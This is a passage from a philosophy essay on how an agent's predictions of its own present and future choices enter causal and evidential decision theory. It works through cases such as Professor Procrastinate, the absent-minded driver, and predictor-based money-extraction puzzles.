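An agent's credence about its own act can also affect what it should do. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses an example by Andy Egan. A woman has a gun aimed at a king whose death would make things better. Shooting is worth 10 if she hits him and −10 if she misses, and refraining is worth 0. In her population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. 70% of people with the lesion have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. If her credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, she values shooting at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 21% of the population have the lesion and shoot, and 7% lack it and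 shoot, so three quarters of those who shoot have the lesion. If her credence is 0.75, she values shooting at 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. If she notices that she is inclined to shoot, she has evidence that she would miss, and Joyce holds that she should take it into account before acting.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes the thesis as the view that it is not rational, while deliberating, to consider evidence about what one is likely to do. The shooting case suggests that even this view is too strong. The defensible claim is that the likelihood of doing something is not, by itself, a reason to do it.

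### Tomorrow's choice

Levi's argument fails at its first step if the student hears of the bet on Monday, because she then has two options instead of four. She can take the bet or refuse it, but she cannot choose on Monday to go out on Tuesday. Suppose the bet pays 10 cents if she goes out on Tuesday, which is too little to affect what she does then. The most she should pay for it is 10 cents multiplied by her credence that she will go out. If that credence is 0.9, her price is 9 cents, as it would be for the same bet on a 90% chance of rain.

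Levi agrees. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, he says that an agent at the first stage of a sequence may well have credences about its choice at the second, because it does not yet regard the second-stage options as available. He lets an agent predict its own choices at other times in the same way as it predicts other people's. In 1978 Spohn seemed open to extending the thesis to future acts, but by 1999 he allowed credences in them. Frederic Schick, however, applies the weak thesis to future choices, arguing that a person can already agonize over them. But the student can agonize all Monday about what to do on Tuesday without settling it.

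The idea that credences are betting rates does not by itself distinguish present choices from future ones. Rabinowicz points out that offering the student a large prize on Monday for studying on Tuesday would make her more likely to study, which would change the probability that the bet is supposed to measure. His solution is to imagine a bet that she would forget as soon as she took it, so that it could not influence what she does on Tuesday. This would not help with a choice she makes at the same moment as the bet, because she would have no time to forget it.

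Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, draws the same boundary with a different argument. Eve is deciding whether to lend Clive \$1,000. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predictions, warns her that he won't repay it, and also predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. If Eve refuses, she makes that second prediction false, and with Cassandra's record damaged, the warning may no longer be reliable enough to justify refusing. If she lends the money, the record improves, and the warning is then reliable enough to show that she should have refused. Gaifman concludes that Eve cannot use a forecast of the choice she is now making as a reason for making it. He lets agents refer freely to their future choices, because doing so doesn't create this circularity.

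An agent that can predict tomorrow's choice but not today's can still use backward induction. In Rabinowicz's two-player example, X can stop the game at once, which gives each player 9, or pass the move to Y. Y can stop, which gives each player 0, or pass the move back. X then chooses between 0 for each and 10 for each. Even if Y is certain to pass, X should pass at the start only if X's credence in choosing the 10 at the end is above 0.9. Without a credence in that later choice, X could not compare passing with stopping.

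The strong thesis causes a problem when today's choice is evidence about tomorrow's. Suppose the student would be 60% likely to study if she promised a friend and 10% likely otherwise. If her overall credence in studying were 0.35, the probability calculus would fix her credence in promising at (0.35 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5. So if the thesis is right, she can't have an overall credence in studying either while she is deciding whether to promise. She doesn't need one to decide, because CDT uses only her chances of studying with the promise and without it.

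Hájek gives a harder case. He is choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight, and believes he will make the same choice next Tuesday because his reasons will be the same. Tonight's choice doesn't influence next Tuesday's, so CDT treats next Tuesday's choice as a state, and it weights states by unconditional credences. But if he were 70% confident of choosing pizza next Tuesday, he would have to be 70% confident of choosing it tonight, which the strong thesis rules out. Without a credence for next Tuesday's choice, CDT can't compare tonight's options unless one is better in every state.

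Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the being's prediction in place of the later choice, and Levi concludes that it is not a proper decision problem. Joyce rejects the strong thesis, and other causal decision theorists will probably have to do the same if they want to give a verdict in every case where a later choice is correlated with the present one but not influenced by it.

### Resolving against the evidence

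Some philosophers think that predicting one's own future choices is the wrong way to approach them, even if it is possible. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), which Liu and Price quote extensively, starts from the fact that someone who is asked whether she believes it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about herself. Likewise, when she asks herself what she is going to do, she normally considers what there is most reason to do, and she knows the answer by deciding. She could instead study her past behavior, as a psychologist might, but she would then be treating herself as someone who happens to be her.

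Liu and Price apply this only to present choices. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. She can charge him for today's toast because his first answer is an order, but his second is only a forecast, and he owes her nothing however often it is wrong. To charge him for tomorrow's toast, she has to change the rules so that guests order a day ahead.

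A resolution is harder to classify, because it is a decision today about conduct that will require many further decisions. Berislav Marušić, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), argues that someone who resolves or promises to do something difficult can rationally believe she will do it, as long as doing it is up to her, even though the evidence suggests she may well fail. If she thought she would probably fail, her resolution would not be serious and her promise would not be sincere. He thinks she should settle what she will do by looking at her practical reasons, as she does with any other decision.

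Suppose a smoker resolves on Sunday night to give up for good, knowing that, say, 80% of people like her who make this resolution are smoking again within a year. On Friday a friend offers her a cigarette. The relapse rate gives her no reason to take it. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses a similar case from Arif Ahmed, about a gambling addict who knows she has often given in before. Her record is evidence that she will give in again, but it is not a reason to. Moran and Marušić are right about Friday's choice, and Levi could agree.

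On Sunday, however, she also has to decide whether to join a support group. Suppose that giving up smoking is worth 100 to her, that the time and trouble of joining are worth −5, and that joining would raise her chance of success from 20% to 40%. If she relies on the forecast, joining is worth 40 − 5 = 35 and not joining is worth 20, so she joins. If she is certain she will succeed because she has resolved to, joining is worth 95 and not joining is worth 100, so she doesn't join and will most likely be smoking again within the year.

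Marušić could reply that a serious resolution includes taking sensible precautions. This is plausible, but joining the group is sensible only because she might fail without it, and she needs some idea of how likely she is to fail to judge whether joining is worth the trouble. Perhaps sincerity requires her to believe, in some sense, that she will succeed, but she would still need the forecast to choose her precautions.

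Her resolution also changes the forecast. Suppose only 5% of comparable smokers who make no resolution quit. Resolving is a decision, but it also gives her evidence about herself, which raises her credence that she will quit to 20%. Some of the difference may arise because resolutions influence later choices, and some because more determined people are more likely to make them. Of these two factors, CDT counts only the influence on later choices as a reason to resolve.

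Her decision to quit does not by itself give her a further reason to be confident that she will. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that agents can create evidence about their immediately available acts that outweighs earlier correlations. This applies on Friday, when she will almost certainly refuse the cigarette in front of her once she decides to, whatever her record. But Sunday's decision leaves her with hundreds of later decisions to make, and Joyce says, in a footnote that Liu and Price quote, that this freedom does not extend to acts that will result from future deliberation. The 80% who relapsed had all made the same resolution, so treating it as a further reason for confidence would count it twice. She would need to know something that sets her apart from them, such as that she once went two years without smoking.

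## How a later choice enters the expected-utility calculation

The smoker deciding whether to join a support group multiplied the value of quitting by her chance of quitting with the group, and then by her chance without it. CDT has a general formula for calculations of this kind. Professor Procrastinate is a convenient test case because she has only one later choice. Suppose that agreeing to review the paper and then writing the review is worth 10, agreeing and not writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0.

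### From one stage to two

Lewis's rule is U(a) = Σ C(k) V(a and k), where k ranges over the dependency hypotheses. If another choice will follow a, then V(a and k) is already an average over the acts that might come next. Let b range over those acts. Writing the average out gives

U(a) = Σ C(k) Σ C(b given a and k) V(a, b and k)

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer uses this step to evaluate a case with a predictor, but the step is valid for any two consecutive choices.

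As before, C(k) is the same for every present option. The middle term is the forecast, which is the agent's credence that it will do b later if it does a now and k is true. V(a, b and k) is the value of doing a and then b if k is true.

If the professor is 30% confident that she would write the review if she agreed to, agreeing is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4. Declining is worth 0, so she should decline. She could also treat "would write if she agreed" and "would not write if she agreed" as states, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The probability that she writes, given that she agrees, is then 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and agreeing is still worth −4.

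The two methods can disagree if her hypotheses leave something out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she is well rested and an 80% chance that she is exhausted, though she can't tell which. If she agreed, her chance of writing the review would be 0.9 if she is rested and 0.15 if she is exhausted, or 0.3 overall. Suppose also that she agrees to 80% of requests when rested and only 20% when exhausted. She is then rested half the times she agrees, and she writes 52.5% of the reviews she agrees to write. If her hypotheses leave out tiredness, the middle term is 0.525 and agreeing seems to be worth 0.5, which is better than declining. But agreeing would only be a sign that she was rested and wouldn't make her any less tired. When "rested" and "exhausted" are separate hypotheses with their original credences of 0.2 and 0.8, agreeing is worth −4. So the formula is causal only if k includes everything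 that is relevant to the later act and that the present act doesn't influence.

Some causal decision theorists define the theory by *imaging*, which moves the agent's credence from the possibilities in which it does not do a to the most similar ones in which it does. They must then say how the moved credence divides between writing and not writing. Spencer explains that on Lewis's equation it divides in the agent's existing proportions, so agreeing is still worth −4. On a rival view that Spencer also considers, it divides equally, so agreeing would be worth −0.4 if the professor were 10% confident that she would agree, and −3.6 if she were 90% confident. This seems wrong, since nothing she knows about herself suggests even odds of writing.

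### Keeping the correlation or cutting it

In these examples, the value of a review depended only on whether she wrote it. The middle term matters more when the same fact affects both what she will do and how much her choice matters. A more diligent professor, for example, would write the review 60% of the time. She enjoys reading papers that are nearly ready but puts off papers with serious gaps, which are the ones that most need her help. She doesn't yet know which kind this paper is.

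| | Nearly ready (0.5) | Serious gap (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she writes, if she agrees | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Value of agreeing and writing | 4 | 16 |
| Value of agreeing and not writing | −4 | −16 |
| Value of declining | 0 | 0 |

The two-stage formula gives agreeing a value of 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 16 − 0.7 × 16) = 1.6 − 3.2 = −1.6. She should decline, although she would probably write the review. Her agreeing does not influence the state of the paper, and under CDT she cannot treat it as evidence about the paper. But her *later* act is correlated with the state of the paper, and she would be foolish to ignore that correlation.

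She could instead treat the later act as an *intervention*, which in Judea Pearl's work on causal models means setting something from outside and disregarding whatever would normally have caused it. If somebody else made sure that she wrote the review, the average value over the two kinds of paper would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. If somebody made sure that she didn't, it would be −10. Weighting these figures by her overall odds of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 2, so on this calculation she should agree. This is a mistake, because 0.6 is not her chance of writing the review for either kind of paper. Cutting an act's links to earlier facts makes sense for the act she is choosing now, because her reasons for choosing it should not include what it reveals about those facts, but it makes much less sense for an act that she can only predict.

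She could instead treat agreeing and writing as a single plan and choose it now. The plan is also worth 10, more than declining, so she should agree and write. The arithmetic is the same as for an intervention that makes her write, but here she counts writing as something she can choose today. Possibilists in effect say this about the original professor.

| How she counts the later act | Value of agreeing | Verdict |
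|---|---|---|
| Predicts it, given the state of the paper | −1.6 | Decline |
| Treats it as an intervention, at her overall odds | 2 | Agree |
| Makes it part of a plan she chooses now | 10 | Agree and write |

Spencer notes that CDT would avoid some awkward results if whole sequences of choices were options, but denies that they are. Anyone who accepts the argument that later choices lie outside the agent's present control should agree with Spencer and use the first row.

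The three methods can give the same result. If the professor were certain to write regardless of the state of the paper, the middle term would be 1 in both columns, and agreeing would be worth 10 under all three.

### A rule for many steps

Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same question when they design agents that act repeatedly. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that is part of the world it acts on. At each step it takes an action and then receives a *percept*, an observation that carries some utility. A hidden state s may affect both its actions and its percepts. The agent has a model of all this, including probabilities for its own future actions. A *policy* is a plan that covers every possible history of actions and percepts.

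For a history h, the causal value of taking action a next and then following a given policy is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e given h and do(a)) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e))

The sum runs over the possible next percepts e, and u(e) is the utility of e. V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy after e. The expression do(a) marks an intervention, which means that the agent uses its probabilities for the hidden state given the history so far, without updating them on a. The agent should adopt a policy whose action has the highest value after every history, so it can't rely on a later action that it will want to change when the time comes.

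Everitt and colleagues find two ways to extend EDT to many steps, treating either an agent's next action or his whole policy as evidence. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent who may be infected can pay 4 to see a doctor, who will remove the parasite. If he doesn't go, he may meet a kitten, and as an evidential reasoner he won't pet it, because petting it would be evidence that he is infected. If he considers only his next action, skipping the doctor is worth about −4.3, so he goes. If he considers his whole policy, the fact that he would refuse to pet a kitten suggests that he is healthy. Skipping the doctor is then worth about −3.5, so he stays at home.

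CDT has only one extension of this kind. Intervening on tomorrow's action cuts the action's link to the hidden state, so the action can't provide evidence about that state. Nor can it affect today's percept, because causes come before their effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent therefore assigns the same probabilities to the next percept whether it intervenes only on its next action or on all its future actions.

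Their rule treats later acts as interventions. It also uses policies, but the agent can only choose a policy whose every part is best when its turn comes. The agent's model contains probabilities for its own later actions, but the agent never uses them to weight those actions. A Professor Procrastinate who followed this rule would see that writing will be better than not writing once she has agreed, so she would value agreeing at 10, even if her model assigned a 70% probability to her not writing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actual actions may differ from the ones it planned. Their rule suits an agent that, unlike the professor, can count on choosing well later.

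It also departs from CDT in a less obvious way. Once an action is part of the history, the agent treats it as evidence about the hidden state. This is sensible when looking back, but the formula for V(h, a) includes later values computed from a history that contains a. In the one-step version of the kitten example, the agent has a 50% chance of having the parasite. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting is worth 1 and the illness is worth −10. CDT gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, while EDT gives −7 and −2. Now suppose the illness strikes one step after the petting, and nothing else in between is informative. When the agent calculates the value of that later step, the petting is already in the history, so the probability of infection has risen to 0.8. The values that were meant to be causal become −7 and −2, and the agent refuses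 to pet the kitten only because the illness comes later. The examples Everitt and colleagues work through don't reveal this, because the first actions in them are equally likely in every hidden state. The two-stage formula avoids the problem because the agent fixes C(k) before acting and uses it for everything that follows.

### The absent-minded driver

So far the agent has always known which choice it was making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe someone who doesn't. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

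He can't plan to do different things at the two exits. Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. But he can do better by randomizing, for example by tossing a coin at each exit. If he drives on with probability p each time, his plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein argue that he will want to change his mind while driving. In the simpler case, he can't randomize and has planned to drive on. When he sees an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and driving on is worth only 1. He now prefers to leave, even though his tastes haven't changed since he was in the bar and he has learned nothing, because he already knew that he would reach an exit. Then he notices that if he is someone who leaves when he sees an exit,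 he would have left at the first one. So this must be the first exit, and he should drive on.

Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. If he follows the best plan over many nights, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so at any exit his credence that it is the first should be 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders the probability p with which he will drive on, both here and at any later exit. The expected value is

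0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is 1.6 for the planned p of 2/3 but rises to 1.8 when p is 1/3, so he wants to leave twice as often as he planned. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

### Holding the other exit fixed

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. They object to the calculation the driver makes while driving because, if he is at the first exit, changing p changes both what he does now and what he will do at the next one. He can decide only what to do at the exit in front of him, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while recognizing that he will follow the same reasoning there.

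A causal decision theorist would say that the driver's present choice doesn't influence his choice at the other exit. He doesn't know whether that other choice is in the future or the past, but the claim holds either way. If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his credence of 0.6 in being at the first exit splits into 0.4 that he is there and would drive on at the second, and 0.2 that he is there and would turn off at the second.

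| | First exit, would drive on at the second (0.4) | First exit, would leave at the second (0.2) | Second exit (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drive on | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and driving on is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein do the same calculation in their original paper, as a "modified" version of Strotz's approach, and prove that the best plan always passes this test.

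The similarity between the two exits still limits what the driver can reasonably expect of himself, although he doesn't count the match between his choices as an effect of his choice here. If he expected always to drive on at the other exit, he would want to leave at this one, and if he expected always to leave there, he would want to drive on here. In both cases, his forecast would not match his own reasoning. A forecast of 2/3 is the only one he can rely on and still act in line with.

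The plan was worth 4/3 in the bar and is now worth 1.6, even though he has learned nothing. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), explains why this kind of change is harmless. A passenger rides in a car that drives on with probability 1/2 at each of two exits she can't tell apart. Before the trip, she gives the car a 1/4 chance of passing both. At an exit, she gives it a 1/3 chance, because she may already be at the second. A \$30 ticket that pays \$100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good buy at each exit. If she buys one at every exit she reaches, she makes \$5 on average. She would have endorsed this policy before setting out, so she hasn't changed her mind. A ticket bought at the start is a different bet, because she would never buy it twice.

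### Objections to the fix

The driver is indifferent only if his credence that he is at the first exit is exactly 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss another way to form this credence, which is to divide the probability of each whole trip equally among the exits it reaches. If he follows the best plan, this method gives him a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Driving on is then worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3, so he should drive on with certainty, which again conflicts with the plan.

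They have no firm view about which beliefs are right, but they show that the second kind can lose money. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a forgetful traveller will make one stop or two identical ones. With beliefs of the second kind, her credence in the one-stop trip is 1/2 whenever she stops. At each stop, she will accept a bet that pays \$1.10 if the trip has one stop and costs her \$1 if it has two. On a two-stop trip she takes the bet twice and loses \$2, so on average she loses 45 cents per trip. This gives the driver some reason to prefer 0.6, though it assumes that a pattern of losing bets reveals a faulty belief.

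Even with the right credence, CDT permits the driver to follow the plan of driving on with probability 2/3 but gives him no reason to prefer it, because every probability is worth 1.6 to him at the wheel. If he can't randomize, nothing he does at the exit is stable, though always driving on is then the best plan. Wei Dai objects to this in a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and asks why the driver shouldn't just remember or recalculate the best plan at each exit and carry it out. Plan-based theories recommend doing so, and it doesn't require him to estimate where he is.

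Commenters on the post discuss another proposal, letting the driver's credence about his location vary with p. If he drives on with probability p, his credence in being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), and his expected value at the wheel is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. The proposal accounts for p's effect on how often he reaches the second exit, but it maximizes the wrong quantity. The numerator is exactly twice the plan's expected value at the bar. Dividing it by 1 + p, the average number of exits he reaches per trip, favors plans that take him to fewer exits, even though he doesn't care how many he reaches.

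Holding the other choice fixed can also leave an agent stuck with a bad combination of choices. Piccione and Rubinstein give an abstract example of someone who forgets her first move before making her second. For instance, suppose a woman hides her spare key in the morning and has to look for it in the evening, when she will have forgotten where she put it. She has time to look in only one place. Finding the key in the garden is worth 2, finding it under the mat is worth 1, and looking in the wrong place is worth 0. If she expects to look under the mat, she should hide it there. In the evening, if she thinks she hid it under the mat, she should look there. Each choice is best given the other, but she would have done better with the garden. CDT doesn't require her to expect the worse combination, but if she does expect it, CDT gives her no reason to change either choice. Aumann, Hart and Perry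 say that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out, and the same is presumably true of her.

In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that holding the other exit fixed is a plausible assumption, but not that it is the only one. They ask why a driver should believe that changing his mind now is a single event and no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the change of mind may well be evidence about the later choice but does not influence it.

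They also describe a case in which the driver can influence the later choice. A computer program chooses for him at each exit, and he can either accept its choice or replace it, for the rest of the trip, with a program that drives on with a different probability. Suppose the original program uses the best plan, and he assumes that he accepted its choice at any earlier exit. His expected payoff is 1.6 if he accepts its choice now and 1.8 if he switches to a program that drives on with probability 1/3. Because switching would also determine which program chooses at the next exit, CDT now has to count the later act as an effect.

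But his assumption is questionable. If he would switch whenever he had the chance, he would have switched at the first exit, and the new program would have run automatically from then on. Having the chance to switch would therefore show that he was at the first exit, where the new program is worth 1 and the original is worth 4/3. So his reasoning goes in the same circle as in the simplest version of the story. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the usual way of drawing decision trees leaves too much unspecified when memory is imperfect. That seems right about trees in general, but they stipulated at the outset that their driver has no external device to help him keep track. Without one, he has no obvious way to control at one exit what he does at the next, so Aumann, Hart and Perry have the better reading of the original story.

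Itzhak Gilboa goes further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997). He argues that no path in a decision tree should pass through two choice points that the agent can't tell apart. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe his alternative, he replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit, who take each other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, they drive on with probability 2/3. But in another solution, one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. Half the time, the agent who leaves reaches the first exit, and the result is 0. Otherwise, the agent who drives on reaches it, and the other turns off for home at the second exit, which is worth 4. The average is 2, which the driver can't achieve by any plan. The comparison with two people is inexact because they may have different habits, while nothing at either exit would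 lead the driver to act differently there.

Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, develops a general framework in which a single lottery selects one decision tree from a forest, and uses the absent-minded driver as an example. The lottery represents chance events such as noise in a market, while uncertainty about choices, including the agent's own past and future ones, belongs to the structure of each tree. His framework therefore groups an agent's later choice with other people's choices rather than with chance events such as the weather.

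## Paying today to avoid one's own choice tomorrow

The student books a study session to protect herself from a change in her preferences, and Professor Procrastinate declines to review the paper because she would only put it off. But an agent whose preferences never change and who never procrastinates can also have a reason to avoid her own later choice. In some cases with predictors, expecting to follow CDT is enough to give her that reason.

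### Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at \$1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put \$3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer values every dollar equally and has no coin or other device that could make his choice unpredictable. His net gains are as follows.

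| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left that box empty. An observer therefore expects him to lose 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). EDT gives the same figure, so someone who follows EDT would not buy a box.

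Under CDT, the buyer must weight the columns by his unconditional credences p₁, p₂ and p₀ in the predictions "box 1", "box 2" and "neither". His credence that box 1 contains money is p₂ + p₀, and his credence that box 2 does is p₁ + p₀. Since the three credences add up to 1, these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the sums is 1/2 or more. Buying the corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50. This holds whatever he believes about the prediction, so under CDT he should always buy a box.

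Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the observer that his box is probably empty, and he can foresee this before he pays. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that they leave with less money because the being gave them less to choose from. The buyer cannot say this, because he could have kept his dollar.

The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can replace the \$3 with any prize between \$2 and \$2/(1 − 2ε). With 55% accuracy and a prize of \$2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents, after paying, from buying one of the boxes, while an observer expects him to lose 5.5 cents.

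### Opting out on Monday

An average loss may not persuade a causal decision theorist, since the dispute with EDT is about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a guaranteed loss. They add a choice *before* the sale, because a buyer who could return the box afterwards for a small fee would foresee returning it and not buy it. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her \$0.20. She hasn't tried to predict his response to this offer, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

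He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, so he is sure that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy either one, and that when the seller is wrong, she has predicted the other box. In the two-stage formula, the prediction is the state and Tuesday's purchase is the later act. If she predicted box 1, he is 75% likely to buy box 1 and lose \$1, and 25% likely to buy box 2 and gain \$2. The figures are the same if she predicted box 2. Letting the sale go ahead is therefore worth

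0.5 × (0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2) + 0.5 × (0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2) = −0.25

Cancelling is worth −0.20, so according to CDT, he should cancel. He loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have lost nothing by refusing the offer on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday.

When the buyer decides what to do on Monday, he treats his Tuesday purchase as one more uncertain fact about the world and uses everything he knows about it, including how well the seller can predict it.

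The result changes if, on Monday, he treats Tuesday's purchase as an intervention. He then ignores what the purchase would reveal about the prediction, so he values each box at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.50. He refuses to cancel, and his calculations on the two days agree, but on Tuesday he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. His calculations would also agree if he treated the purchase as evidence on both days, as EDT does. He would then expect to buy nothing on Tuesday and have no reason to cancel.

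| How he treats the link between purchase and prediction | Value on Monday of letting the sale go ahead | What he does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it on Monday, ignores it on Tuesday (CDT) | −0.25 | Cancels | −0.20 |
| Ignores it on both days | 0.50 | Buys a box | −0.25 |
| Counts it on both days (EDT) | 0 | Buys nothing | 0 |

So consistency alone doesn't help him. By ignoring the link on both days, he avoids a certain loss of 20 cents but takes on a slightly larger average loss.

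### Spencer's two rooms

Spencer argues against CDT with a similar pair of choices, but his argument doesn't rely on the agent losing money. It uses a case that he and Ian Wells call the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing \$40. The two boxes together contain \$100, which a reliable predictor has divided between them to frustrate her.

| | Predicted box A | Predicted box B | Predicted envelope |
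|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The values of the two boxes add up to 100 in every column, so under CDT at least one box is always worth 50 or more, and the envelope is never the best option. Many people think she should take the envelope anyway.

In Two Rooms, the agent first chooses between Room 1, where she gets \$35, and Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. Spencer says that a decision *forces* an amount if the agent knows that every option in it yields that amount, and *guarantees* an amount if she knows of some particular option that yields it. Room 1 forces \$35 and Room 2 guarantees \$40.

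1. A rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to a decision that forces a smaller amount. Spencer calls this the Guaranteed Principle.
2. If CDT is true, a rational agent *embodies* it, meaning that she knows she always chooses an option that CDT recommends.
3. So if CDT is true, an agent who embodies it strictly prefers Room 2.
4. But an agent who embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 1.
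5. So CDT is false.

The case for the Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. She would rather be forced to take \$40 than \$35, and adding options alongside the \$40 shouldn't make the choice less attractive. Spencer restricts the principle to perfectly rational agents who expect to remain so, because someone with a brain lesion that makes her pick the worst available option has good reason to avoid having bad options.

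The fourth step depends on a calculation. Suppose the agent gives credence 0.4 to A containing the whole \$100, 0.4 to B containing it, and 0.2 to an even split. Once she is in Room 2, each box is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 50 to her. At the doors, however, she is predicting which box she will take. She knows that it won't be the envelope. If one box contains everything, suppose she thinks she has only a 20% chance of picking it. Entering Room 2 is then worth

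0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.2 × 50 = 26

Since 26 is less than 35, she chooses Room 1. If she thinks the predictor is almost perfect, entering Room 2 is worth close to 0.

On versions of CDT that use imaging, the calculation stays the same if the credence moved to entering Room 2 is split between A and B in the agent's existing proportions. Spencer also considers the rival view that it is split equally. On that view, with an almost perfect predictor, the possibilities in which she was going to enter Room 2 anyway are worth about 0, while those that imaging moves there are worth 50 on average. If q is her credence that she will enter, entering is worth about 50(1 − q), so it looks worse the more confident she is that she will enter. When q is 0.3, both rooms are worth 35 and she is indifferent, but this still violates the Guaranteed Principle, which requires her to prefer Room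 2.

A causal decision theorist could reject the principle, since extra options can be bad for an agent if other people respond to them. But nobody responds to anything here. The Frustrater has already acted, and Room 2 contains the \$40 envelope and a box with at least \$50 however the prediction turned out. The extra options can harm the agent only through her own choice among them. Someone who rejects the principle must therefore say that a perfectly rational agent sometimes needs protection from her own rational choices. (It doesn't help to compare her earlier and later selves to two people with conflicting aims, because both rank every course of action through Room 2 above Room 1.)

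### A link that counts on only one day

Oesterheld and Conitzer's case and Spencer's both depend on the fact that a CDT agent ignores what a present act indicates about the prediction when she evaluates that act, but considers what a later act indicates when she evaluates the later one. Joyce accepts this, writing in 2018 that "CDT assesses future acts using their current news values", as it does with anything else outside the agent's current control (quoted in Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*).

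Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that an agent's perspective can reasonably change over time. Suppose the being in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on a brain scan. Before the scan, an agent who follows CDT would pay to bind herself to taking one box. After the scan, she would take both. This change is easy to defend, because she can no longer influence what is in the opaque box. EDT leads to a similar reversal if both boxes are transparent. An agent who follows EDT would pay to bind herself to taking one box before she looks, but would take both afterward because she has seen what they contain.

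The seller made her prediction before the buyer's choices on Monday and Tuesday, and he learns nothing about it between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that his perspective changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones.

Ahmed has a case in which the difference is even harder to defend. One of two boxes contains \$1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept a free \$1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already detected one of two signatures. If it detected the first, she will very likely end up with A, and the experimenters put the million in B. If it detected the second, she will very likely end up with B, and they put the million in A. Accepting the \$1,000 doesn't affect her signature, which box she ends up with or where the million is.

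Suppose the signature is 99% reliable. Her credences that the million is in A and that it is in B add up to 1, so by CDT's calculation, taking one of the boxes now is worth at least \$500,000. She predicts that if she waits, she will probably take the empty box, so waiting is worth \$1,000 + 0.01 × \$1,000,000 = \$11,000. Under CDT, she should therefore turn down the free \$1,000.

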